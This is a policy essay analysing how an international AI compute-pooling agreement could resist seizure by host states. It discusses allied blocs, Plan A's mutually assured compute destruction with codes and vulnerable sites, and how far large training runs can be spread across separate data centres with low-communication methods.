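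If each ally had a two-thirds chance of joining a seizure, a leader who needed three allies would get all of them only 30% of the time. A secret promise to break a treaty may be even less reliable than a public promise of defence. But a two-thirds chance of cooperation is still far too high for negotiators to treat allies as independent. The agreement could try to lower that chance by rewarding any host that reports a plot, perhaps with some of the plotters' chips.

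### Counting blocs

The safest approach is to count each bloc of allies as one host. Sixteen equal hosts can withstand three colluders at a 20% danger line. But if they belong to four blocs of four, each bloc has 25% of the pool and can cross the line on its own. The formula still works if *n* is the number of equal blocs. At the same danger line, the pool needs six independent blocs to withstand a seizure by one of them, and eleven to withstand a seizure by two.

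Probably fewer than six independent blocs could each host a large part of the pool. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Beijing might see a pool spread across the United States and the 18 allies exempt from the Diffusion Rule's limits as having only one host.

Governments will disagree about who belongs to which bloc. China might count Japan's chips with America's, while Japan would insist that it makes its own decisions. Negotiators could ask each major party for its own list of blocs and require the pool to stay within the agreed limits on every list, so they would not have to settle the disagreement.

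The companies that run the data centres can also link host states. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that operators do not always have their headquarters in the country where the data centre is. An operator's home government can use it to exert influence abroad. If one company runs the sites in four host states, its home government has experienced staff and a common software system in all four. The local police can still shut the company out, but if the host governments want to cooperate, sharing an operator makes it much easier for them to combine their chips.

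Adding more hosts from the same bloc does little to limit what the bloc can seize. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about voting: a state with several representatives would have an incentive to make them all vote together. New hosts outside the main blocs are more useful. Suppose two rival blocs each have 45% of the pool, an unaligned country has 10%, and control becomes dangerous above half. Either bloc can pass half by winning over or occupying that one country. If five unaligned countries have 2% each instead, a bloc needs three of them. Either bloc could still use its own 45% for a very large training run, so this arrangement protects only against a seizer that needs more than half the pool.

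## Rivals holding each other's chips

Adding hosts offers limited protection when two rival powers and their allies own most of the chips. Another approach is for the rivals to hold each other's chips. If the United States can take or destroy China's chips, and China can take or destroy America's, each government has something to lose by breaking the agreement. However, a government holding a rival's chips may prefer to keep them.

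### What makes a good hostage

Rulers who had no court to enforce their treaties used to exchange hostages, often relatives, so that each had a reason to keep his word. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the nuclear balance of terror as a modern and much larger version of this practice. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to send hostages abroad, because each country's people were already within range of the other's missiles.

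Oliver Williamson, also an economist, applied the idea to business in his 1983 paper "Credible Commitments". Suppose a customer asks a supplier to buy equipment that no other customer needs. The supplier loses its investment if the customer later cancels, so the supplier asks for a hostage, something valuable that the customer forfeits by cancelling. But the supplier may be tempted to provoke a cancellation and keep the hostage. Williamson gives the example of a king choosing which of two daughters, whom he loves equally, to offer as a hostage. He should offer the less beautiful one, because her captor has less reason to keep her.

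A good hostage is valuable to the giver and of little use to the holder. Cold War cities met both conditions, since a destroyed city was a terrible loss to its own country and worth nothing to the attacker. Chips meet only the first condition. They are expensive and their owner's economy may depend on them, but a rival that seizes them can use them to train its own models. Williamson's model includes the share of a hostage's value that the holder can realise, and the equivalent for chips is the usable fraction, *f*.

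Williamson also examined cases in which both sides make themselves vulnerable to each other. Oil companies in Canada supplied each other with petroleum products in different regions, so a company that cut off its partner in one region risked losing its own supply in another. Rivals holding each other's chips would be a much less stable arrangement, because a government that seizes a rival's data centre gains a working data centre, while an oil company would not have gained a refinery by cutting off its partner.

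### What happens when both sides seize

Suppose countries A and B each own 1 million H100e, and each hosts all of the other's chips. The table gives illustrative figures for how much computing power each could use if the agreement broke down.

| Situation | *f* = 1 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, and both break the agreement at home | 1 million each | 1 million each | 1 million each |
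| Swap, A has seized and B has not reacted | A 2 million, B 0 | A 1.5 million, B 0 | A 1 million, B 0 |
| Swap, both have seized | 1 million each | 500,000 each | 0 each |

If seized chips are fully usable, two countries that seize each other's chips end up with a million each, the same number they would have had by keeping their own chips at home. In either case, each country could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. Retaliation would leave a treaty-breaker no worse off, so the threat of it does not deter seizure.

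The swap may even make a breakdown more likely. A government that breaks the agreement without a swap has no more chips than its rival, but under a swap, the government that moves first can use both the chips it seizes and its own chips abroad until the other side reacts. With 2 million H100e, it would need only about a week for the Grok 4 run, and its rival would have no chips during that week.

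More generally, if each country places *S* chips with the other, a mutual seizure leaves each of them (1 − *f*) × *S* chips worse off than if it had kept them at home. This loss is the deterrent, and it is zero when *f* is 1. It is large only if the seizer's engineers cannot get the chips running, or if the owner can disable or destroy them. In the earlier example, where *f* = 0.54, each country would end up with 540,000 H100e, and the Grok 4 run would take about 27 days instead of 14.

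But both countries would suffer that loss equally, so neither would fall behind. An equal swap with a low *f* helps under the absolute test, because it slows a dangerous training run, but not under the relative test, because 540,000 against 540,000 is the same ratio as a million against a million.

The United States and China do not have equal stocks of AI chips. In Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast interview with two of Plan A's planners, Romeo Dean put American AI compute at five or six times China's and expected the gap to widen to about ten times by 2029. At that ratio, if each country hosted all of the other's chips and could use them fully, a mutual seizure would give China ten chips for every one it lost, so Washington would never agree to the arrangement. If the two countries swapped equal numbers instead, nine-tenths of the American chips would remain out of China's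 reach, and Beijing would have little protection. Letting each side destroy the other's chips but not use them would avoid both problems.

### Where Plan A would put the chips

Plan A includes an arrangement of this kind, which its planners call *mutually assured compute destruction* (MACD). Each side could destroy the other's AI data centres and would expect the same in return. Thomas Larsen, the other planner in the Reserve interview, called it perhaps the most controversial part of the plan. He wanted the plan to fail gracefully if, for example, a new president set out to reverse everything the previous one had done.

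The stock of chips keeps growing under Plan A, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had postponed. Destroying the chips built since the agreement would put both sides back roughly where they started.

MACD therefore covers only new data centres. Forethought describes it as covering nearly all of each side's data centres, which would be almost equivalent after a few years. If the stock grows a hundredfold by 2033, about 99% of the chips will be new. Each country would also keep in "cold storage" about as much compute as it had before the agreement, and its rival could not destroy this reserve.

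Kokotajlo recommends two methods of destruction and would use both:

- **Codes.** American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.
- **Location.** New American data centres would go to a country such as Mongolia, and new Chinese ones to a country such as Canada.

Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so in a crisis Chinese troops could take over the American sites in Mongolia, and American troops the Chinese sites in Canada, without either side firing missiles at the other's homeland. Kokotajlo treats both host countries as examples and would accept others. The location method is a backup in case someone finds a way round the codes. He proposed both methods because some people he had spoken to thought Americans would never build their data centres in Mongolia, while others thought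 politicians would never trust a technical off switch.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, but they thought data centres were already easy enough to sabotage, whereas Plan A would deliberately make them vulnerable.

Destroying the data centres would not be enough if their owner could quickly replace them. According to Forethought, Plan A would also confine each side's chip factories and robots to special economic zones that the other side could easily destroy. By the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy.

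Kokotajlo expects that if the agreement collapsed, the two governments would start racing again and probably destroy each other's new chips. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be messy and quite bad, but no worse than if they had never made the agreement, and perhaps somewhat better because safety research would have advanced in the meantime. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the planners put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%.

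### Seizing chips and destroying them

Under Plan A's two methods, China can withhold a code, which only takes compute away from the United States, or send troops, which may also gain compute for China. Kokotajlo speaks of each side "annexing" the other's data centres, and presumes that the people inside would destroy their own chips before the troops arrived, so that nobody would have them. But if the staff were too slow or refused, the troops would capture a working data centre.

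Plan A's ownership shares for 2040 are 35% for the United States and 20% for China. If each country captured all of the other's chips intact, and both left their cold storage untouched, the American share would fall to 20% and China's would rise to 35%. China would gain as long as it could use more than about 57% of the chips it captured.

Putting the chips in a third country gives the staff some warning, because an invading army has to cross a border to reach them. If American chips were in China itself, Chinese police could have them under guard within minutes.

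The codes do not solve the problem as Kokotajlo describes them. If American chips need a code from China, the United States cannot use them against China's wishes. But if the Chinese army captures those chips, China already has the code. Requiring a code from the owner as well would close this gap:

| Who takes control of the chips | Chips need the rival's code | Chips need the rival's and the owner's codes |
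|---|---|---|
| The owner, breaking the agreement | They stop | They stop |
| The rival, after capturing them | They keep working | They stop |
| The host country, acting alone | They stop | They stop |

With two codes, a chip comes close to Williamson's ideal hostage, because when it is seized, its owner loses it and nobody else can use it. Unlike a destroyed chip, however, a locked one may still become useful to the captor, whose engineers can work on breaking the lock for as long as they like. Until locks can reliably withstand this, the owner needs a way to physically destroy the chips at short notice and a reason to trust the people who would have to do it.

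### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Forethought considers this the most serious problem with MACD. In the nuclear version, the United States does not attack Russia because it knows that Russia would strike back. Likewise, under MACD, the United States does not destroy China's data centres because it knows that China would destroy American ones. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages each side from punishing the other for cheating.

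Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion, and China must decide whether to destroy the American chips. Let *E* be the cost to China of losing its own chips in return, and *D* the cost of losing the race or of someone losing control of the AI. Let *r* be the amount by which destroying the chips reduces the chance of that outcome. China gains from carrying out the threat only if

*r* × *D* > *E*

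If *D* is 100 and *E* is 10 early in the agreement, destruction is worthwhile when it cuts the danger by more than 10 percentage points. Kokotajlo expects the economic damage to grow as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. If *E* rises to 50, destruction has to cut the danger by more than 50 points. The threat would therefore become less credible in the same years that the growing stock of chips made an intelligence explosion faster.

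The benefit *r* could also be small. A careful cheater would first undermine the monitoring and start in secret, while steadily copying its new models and methods to a safe place. By the time China destroyed the data centres, the United States might already have the better AI. Forethought puts the shares of compute in cold storage at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, so mutual destruction would also cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

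Domestic politics would make the decision even harder. Companies and citizens would feel the damage immediately, while people would still disagree about the danger. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

When 80,000 Hours put this objection to Kokotajlo, he agreed that the losses would be huge and said that they should be. If the losses from destruction were small, governments would threaten it over every tariff. If governments could not do it at all, a major power could start an intelligence explosion and get away with it. He wants the losses to be large enough that governments would accept them only to stop something worse.

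He also described how the threat might fail. In his scenario, after several good years, companies tell a new American president who favours AI that they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but think things will probably be fine, and nobody wants to wreck the economy over a danger that may not exist. The United States goes ahead, expecting them not to carry out the threat. Kokotajlo still thinks this is much better than the present course, because the world has had extra years to prepare and the remaining risk is low enough for the other governments to tolerate.

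This is a reasonable answer if governments judge the risk correctly. Kokotajlo admits that everything depends on that, and he ranks regulators approving a dangerous system as the most likely way for Plan A to fail. His answer works less well for a government that is very frightened but expects mutual destruction to leave it even further behind. That government has a good reason not to act that is unrelated to the size of the danger.

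As a possible fix, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, and a cheater could no longer count on several days of indecision. But a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it, and two governments that fear losing control of AI would be letting it decide whether to attack.

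Forethought would prefer to start with fewer chips. The agreement would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If it collapsed, countries would have to build the hardware before they could race. Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers Plan A's approach because governments can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm, and because spare compute would let developers choose safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient. A smaller pool would leave less to seize, but faster progress in algorithms would also force the country caps down.

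### Disputes and unclear signals

Most disagreements would be about something less dramatic than an intelligence explosion. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning while it works. Safety checks depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could become dangerous afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

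In a forum exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic objected that this is only half of an agreement. The plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. Treaties usually limit the opportunities for threats, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The critic asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic also doubted that the planners could easily add a dispute procedure, because any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

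One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The planner thought even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation, in which countries have neither transparency nor a way to stop each other. In the interview, Kokotajlo added that governments could use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, for dangers that did not justify destruction. These replies explain why the world might be better off with the agreement, but not why a government would sign it before knowing how it would settle disputes, which was the critic's main point.

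The codes could provide some of the missing steps. A chip that stops for lack of a code is undamaged and could restart once the code arrives. A treaty could allow a government to suspend, for example, 5% of its rival's chips for a week while experts investigate a complaint. But governments would use a sanction more often if it were easy to impose and reverse, and Kokotajlo wants to avoid a world in which they switch off each other's chips over trade disputes. The treaty would need to limit suspensions to particular violations and have a neutral body confirm each violation.

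The same critic pointed out that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal. Radar stations can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other has this ability. For dangerous AI research, the nearest equivalent would be a panel of experts, who often disagree, announcing that someone might have started it. A government might respond too late to a real danger or act on a false alarm.

To speed up detection, Kokotajlo would require companies to publish what their research clusters are doing as they do it. Rival companies and foreign governments could read the logs and notice a dangerous project almost at once, whereas monthly audits would give a cheater a month to work between visits. Public logs would help as long as they were accurate, but Forethought worries that a country could tamper with the monitoring, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems searching for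 weaknesses. Even accurate logs cannot settle whether a project is dangerous.

The lack of a clear signal matters less for open seizures, which are unmistakable. MACD would be easier to operate if the treaty reserved destruction for plain breaches, such as taking over a site or moving chips without permission, but it would then do less to prevent a dangerous project that its own regulators had approved.

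### Using the threat for other purposes

A government could also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic imagined China concluding that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. China could then trigger the destruction of both countries' chips to come out relatively stronger. American leaders would foresee this and refuse to sign. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would trigger it on a whim. By signing, both countries would accept the definite danger of leaving their economies at a rival's mercy in order to reduce an uncertain danger from AI.

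Kokotajlo's argument about cost deals with part of this. If destruction costs both sides about the same, neither will use it to win an argument over tariffs. The argument does not help if the costs are very unequal. Suppose that losing its chips would cost the United States 30% of its national income and China 10%. China could then threaten destruction to win a concession worth up to 20% of American income. If Washington believed the threat, it would do better to give in than to lose the chips. China would be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would cost it 10% of its own income, but it would lose less than the United States if the bluff went wrong.

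It is hard to predict which side would have the advantage. China might lose less of its economy, as the critic supposes, but it would be left with a tenth of America's compute if the cold storage figures are right. Negotiators could try to equalise the losses by exposing a smaller share of chips for the country that depended on them more. They would have to adjust the shares as the two economies changed, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its dependence.

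A war over something else is a harder case. Kokotajlo mentions a conflict over Taiwan as one way the agreement might break down. Each side would stop sharing information about its AI, suspect the other of racing, and probably destroy the other's chips. The prospect of heavy losses does little to prevent this, because governments at war already accept them.

### The countries that host the hostages

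Friedman complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they are sovereign countries with their own interests. They would host sites that a powerful neighbour might one day invade. Friedman expects them and other countries that matter to the chip supply, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, to demand security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits.

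When 80,000 Hours suggested that Canadians might protest, Kokotajlo replied that the planners could choose another country. He expects many to volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might otherwise have no say in how AI develops. In return for hosting, it could ask to see what the data centres were doing or to own some of them. The host would also gain power over the chips because they would be on its territory, which Kokotajlo calls a huge concession.

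This answers the doubt that any country would agree to host, but the host could then try to seize the chips itself. If nearly all new American chips stood in Mongolia, its government would control more compute than most great powers. The codes would prevent it from using the chips alone, but it could still threaten to destroy them, or let China have them in exchange for protection. Russia, Mongolia's only other neighbour, could also reach the sites. The planners chose a single host for each side, which conflicts with the purpose of a country cap. Under a 10% cap, the American share of 35% would need at least four host countries within China's reach, and the Chinese share of 20% would need at least two within America's.

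Investors would have to accept the arrangement too. In another discussion with the AI Futures Project, a commenter doubted that markets would welcome data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing, and guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50% as large as one caused by dismantling the whole chip supply chain. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, because investors would also expect rapid growth to resume. Owners would certainly want compensation for building somewhere chosen for its vulnerability. Governments would probably have to insure the sites, since few private insurers would cover an invasion foreseen in the treaty.

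The location method is harder to apply when more than two powers can build frontier AI. Forethought gives the example of Europe catching up. If Europe puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither can destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to destroy those within its reach, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

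Codes are easier to extend. A European chip could require codes from both Washington and Beijing, so that either could stop it, wherever it was, by withholding its code. But each additional code gives another government a means of blackmail. Requiring codes from any three of five powers would reduce that danger, but then no single power could be sure of stopping a rival that had two allies among the five.

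### Whether vulnerability invites a first strike

Friedman also argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres might tempt a government to attack first. A country whose nuclear missiles can survive an attack can wait, because it will still be able to strike back. Data centres cannot survive in this way, so a government that expects to lose its chips has a reason to use them while it can, or to take its rival's. A false alarm could set off rapid destruction.

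That temptation would be weaker with codes than with troops. A country can withhold codes without having any chips. If China stopped sending codes to American chips, the United States could still stop sending codes to Chinese ones, so neither would gain by going first. Troops are more dangerous because the side that moves first may capture working chips, as A did in the earlier example, and can reinforce the sites that hold its own. Forethought therefore suggests that neither side should have any military presence near its own data centres or near the country that hosts them. Negotiators would have to decide whether American bases in South Korea and Japan are too close to Mongolia.

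Relying mainly on codes would avoid much of this, but accidents would still be possible. If a cable failed or a government office stopped working, codes might not arrive, and the chips would shut down as though someone had attacked them. Longer-lasting codes would prevent most such accidents, but they would also give a cheating owner more time, since it could break the agreement just after receiving a code and use the chips until that code expired. To keep an owner with 1 million H100e from repeating the Grok 4 run on a single code, codes would have to expire in less than two weeks. If the owner had 10 million, each chip would need a new code from a rival government roughly every day.

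## Running large approved training jobs across separated sites

An agreement that limits dangerous AI may still allow some very large training runs, as Plan A does, but a cap on each site's compute can slow them. Under the earlier illustrative cap of 40,000 H100e, one site would need about a year for a run the size of Grok 4's, and three years for a run three times as large, which is one guess for Anthropic's next big model. To finish the Grok 4-sized run in 90 days, a developer would need about 160,000 H100e, or four full sites working on the same model.

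The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem, because a single site of this size could finish the largest training run the draft allows in less than a day. The problem arises in agreements that let frontier training runs keep growing. It would also affect some countries more than others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* names Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre and estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If sites were capped at the size of Huawei's, the chips in Colossus 2 would have to be spread over 15 locations.

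### Why training chips sit close together

At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and compute the *gradients*, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The simplest way to divide this work among sites is *data parallelism*, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so they start the next step with identical models.

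Inside a site, developers divide the work much more finely. Some chips share the individual multiplications within a layer of the model, while others each take different layers and pass the results along (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). These chips exchange data many times during each training step. Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second and links between servers carry tens, with delays of a few microseconds, so developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Meta combined four ways of dividing the work to train its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s.

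A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so it takes about 5 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 km away, roughly a thousand times the delay between neighbouring servers. That is far too slow for chips that share a single multiplication, but it hardly matters for sites that exchange gradients every few seconds. Each site in a distributed run therefore normally trains a whole copy of the model. A site of 40,000 H100e has plenty of memory for one, since a model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each would fit in the memory of 25 H100s, and training needs only a few times more.

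Another difficulty is that no site can begin a training step until every site has finished the previous one, so a fault at any site stops them all. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

### How long one exchange takes

The gradients take up about as much space as the model. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, every exchange involves 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a link that carries 1 terabit a second (Tbps), each exchange takes 16 seconds.

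If the computing for each step takes 5 seconds and the chips sit idle during the exchange, they work less than a quarter of the time. The 90-day run on four sites then takes about 380 days, slightly longer than one of those sites would need by itself.

The table shows the same calculation for other links. The calculation leaves out signal delay and assumes the chips cannot compute while exchanging data, although in practice they can do some of both at once.

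| Link | Speed | Time for one exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits a second | 3 days | almost none |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 0.3% |
| The example above | 1 Tbps | 16 seconds | 24% |
| Link that slows training by 5% | 64 Tbps | 0.25 seconds | 95% |
| Full capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable | 200 Tbps | 0.08 seconds | 98% |

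A developer can therefore build much faster links or exchange much less data. Large companies have mostly worked on faster links, while volunteer projects have had to reduce the data they exchange.

### Dedicated links between large sites

The main reason to link distant data centres today is to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a prediction that frontier runs will need data centres of five gigawatts by 2030, enough to power New York City, and describes companies quietly turning to training across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. It also reports that Microsoft is building a network to train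 models across different regions.

Epoch AI also assessed whether a much larger run would be feasible. The hypothetical run would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training run.

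With larger batches, the sites exchange gradients less often, but beyond a certain size larger batches add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates that size at about 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for this run, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 5 seconds each. To slow the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second. Signal delay around the ring takes only 24 milliseconds of that, but sending the gradients in the remaining time requires links of 6,000 Tbps, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable.

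The fibre and switches for such links would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers. Epoch AI concludes that the training run would be technically feasible and take at most five extra days.

By the report's measure of computing power, though, even the smallest of these 23 sites would hold around 280,000 H100e, seven times the illustrative site cap and well above the cap for a whole country. A site at the cap of 40,000 H100e would have about 220 of the server racks that Epoch AI assumes. Together their network ports could carry about 6,300 Tbps, roughly half of what the site would need for links to both neighbours. For a run this large, a tight site cap would require a different training method as well as more fibre.

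The trillion-parameter model is much easier to train across separated sites. Its 64 Tbps links would need only two pairs of optical fibres. At Epoch AI's figure of $53,000 per kilometre, laying 3,000 km of underground cable to connect four sites would cost about $160 million, roughly 3% of the price of 160,000 H100s.

Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one. Long links between sites add points of failure and make the software more complicated, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A central cluster can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread their chips mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts. A cap on the size of each site would make them spread their chips much earlier.

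### How low-communication training works

*Low-communication training* lets separate groups of chips work alone for long periods and exchange updates only now and then. The idea is decades old, but the usual starting point for language models is a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, with parameters *θ*.
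2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for *H* steps, typically several hundred, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, *θ<sub>i</sub>*, from the shared starting point and sends the difference to the other sites.
4. The sites average the differences. With *k* sites, the average is Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(*θ* − *θ<sub>i</sub>*).
5. They use Δ to update the shared model, carrying over some of the momentum from earlier updates, and every site begins the next round from the new version.

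The copies drift apart between exchanges, so this method is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues found that the drift did little harm. They trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight separate groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 that ordinary data parallelism reached with the same time and compute but 500 times as much communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model they tried had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 405B.

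In the trillion-parameter example, a 16-second exchange every 500 steps would add less than 1% to the training time. With a 10-gigabit business connection, the chips would still be working about 60% of the time. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would raise this to 86%.

Later versions removed most of the remaining waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while the chips keep computing. A central *synchroniser* merges whatever updates have arrived, without waiting for any group of chips that is late or offline. When a missing group returns, it catches up by copying the current model from another group.

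### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measures how model quality changes with the number of groups. From these results, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that dividing a run among eight groups has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a sixfold loss. By this rough rule, four sites would need 1.3 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model, so a 90-day run would take 118 days.

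Google's 2026 results suggest that the loss can be smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that eight separate groups matched ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard's 2026 summary for Google DeepMind, gives average test scores of 64.1% for separate groups and 64.4% for ordinary training. Sixteen groups did somewhat worse than eight on vision tests with a small model, though the researchers expect larger models and more data to narrow the gap.

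They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread from the Midwest to the West of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data centre, over connections that Douillard puts at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Conventional data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for better links. It is still quite informative for an agreement, because it shows what two data centres could do together with their existing connections.

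The largest model trained over the public internet is bigger, but it was trained on far fewer chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with 70 seconds of exchanging heavily compressed updates until the model had processed 1.1 trillion tokens. The chips were therefore busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a model one-seventh the size.

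Covenant-72B was competitive with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) but lower on a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The two models were trained on different data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of training across separated sites.

Avraham and colleagues instead split Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, into seven consecutive parts, with each machine holding only one. They compressed the data passing between the parts about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run was 63% as efficient as one on H100s in a data centre, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

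Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text, because most of the work is having the model attempt practice tasks, and remote sites can do this with a slightly outdated copy. According to Epoch AI, the INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines this way, and the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

### Why the volunteer record is a poor guide

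Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the largest decentralised run had reached 0.1% of frontier scale by July 2026 fits Covenant-72B well. Training that model took about 5×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Covenant's 20 participants had perhaps 400 H100e between them at the minimum contribution, and one site at the illustrative cap would have a hundred times as many, so the run doesn't show that separated sites can manage only a thousandth of what a single campus can.

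Epoch AI likewise thinks that volunteer networks will run short of chips before bandwidth. The largest decentralised runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five or six years if both trends continued. But even Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had only enough computing power at its peak for a 100-day run of about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI therefore doubts that volunteers will reach the frontier this decade. Host states under a pooling agreement would already have the chips, and could also lay dedicated fibre between their sites.

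Nobody has publicly shown low-communication training at the scale of Grok 4, and larger models may reveal problems that did not appear at 72 billion parameters. Negotiators should still expect it to work, because the experiments have grown from 400 million parameters to 72 billion in a little over two years. If it failed, conventional training over dedicated fibre would be a fallback.

### Three ways to permit a large run

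Suppose the agreement approves a 90-day run that needs 160,000 H100e. The parties could raise the cap for one site, link four ordinary sites in different countries, or temporarily join four sites in the same country. The worst time for a seizure is late in the run, because the host would then gain a partly trained model as well as the chips.

**Raising the cap for one site** is the simplest arrangement for the developer, and the only one that suits every training method. It can stay within the country cap if the host has no other pooled chips. But if the host seizes the site on day 60, it has everything it needs to finish the model in another 30 days. The country cap was based on the assumption that a seizer would start from nothing and that other states would have 90 days to respond. Cutting the site's outside connections would lock out the developer without slowing the host.

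If four linked sites are in four different countries and one host leaves on day 60, that host has 40,000 H100e and would need another 120 days to finish the training run alone. The other three have 120,000 H100e between them and could finish in another 40 days with low-communication training, which lets them continue without the fourth site. Under conventional training, the whole run would stop until the developer restarted it from a saved copy on the three remaining sites, and the network would need another route around the missing site.

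A host could also demand concessions by threatening to cut its link. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want middle-sized AI powers to pool their compute and expect some training runs to connect data centres across borders. But they advise the partners to use as few chips as possible in non-member states, partly because a host could cut off access in a crisis. They also expect concentrated compute to keep a marginal performance advantage over distributed compute.

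A host that stays connected could do subtler damage by sending false updates. Lidin and colleagues faced this problem because they did not know or trust their participants. Their software tested whether contributions improved the model on a small sample of text, chose which ones to include, and limited the influence of unusually large updates. The parties to an agreement could use similar checks, although a government trying to evade them would have more resources than a typical online saboteur.

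The larger problem is that all four hosts have the model, because data parallelism and DiLoCo both put a complete copy at every site. Spreading the chips over four countries therefore also gives four governments a chance to keep the weights. The synchroniser in Google's version is a fifth place to protect, since it holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors. A host that keeps its copy gains a lead over countries that took no part, but not over the other three hosts, which have the same model.

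If the model were split into seven parts, the way Avraham and colleagues split theirs, and no country held all seven, no single host could run the model or continue the training. Their participants received parts according to where the run needed more machines, so an agreement would have to assign parts by country instead. It would also have to protect the saved copies of the model, which the company kept on its own servers in the Pluralis-8B run. At 63% efficiency, the 90-day run would take 143 days, though large data centres with better links should lose less time.

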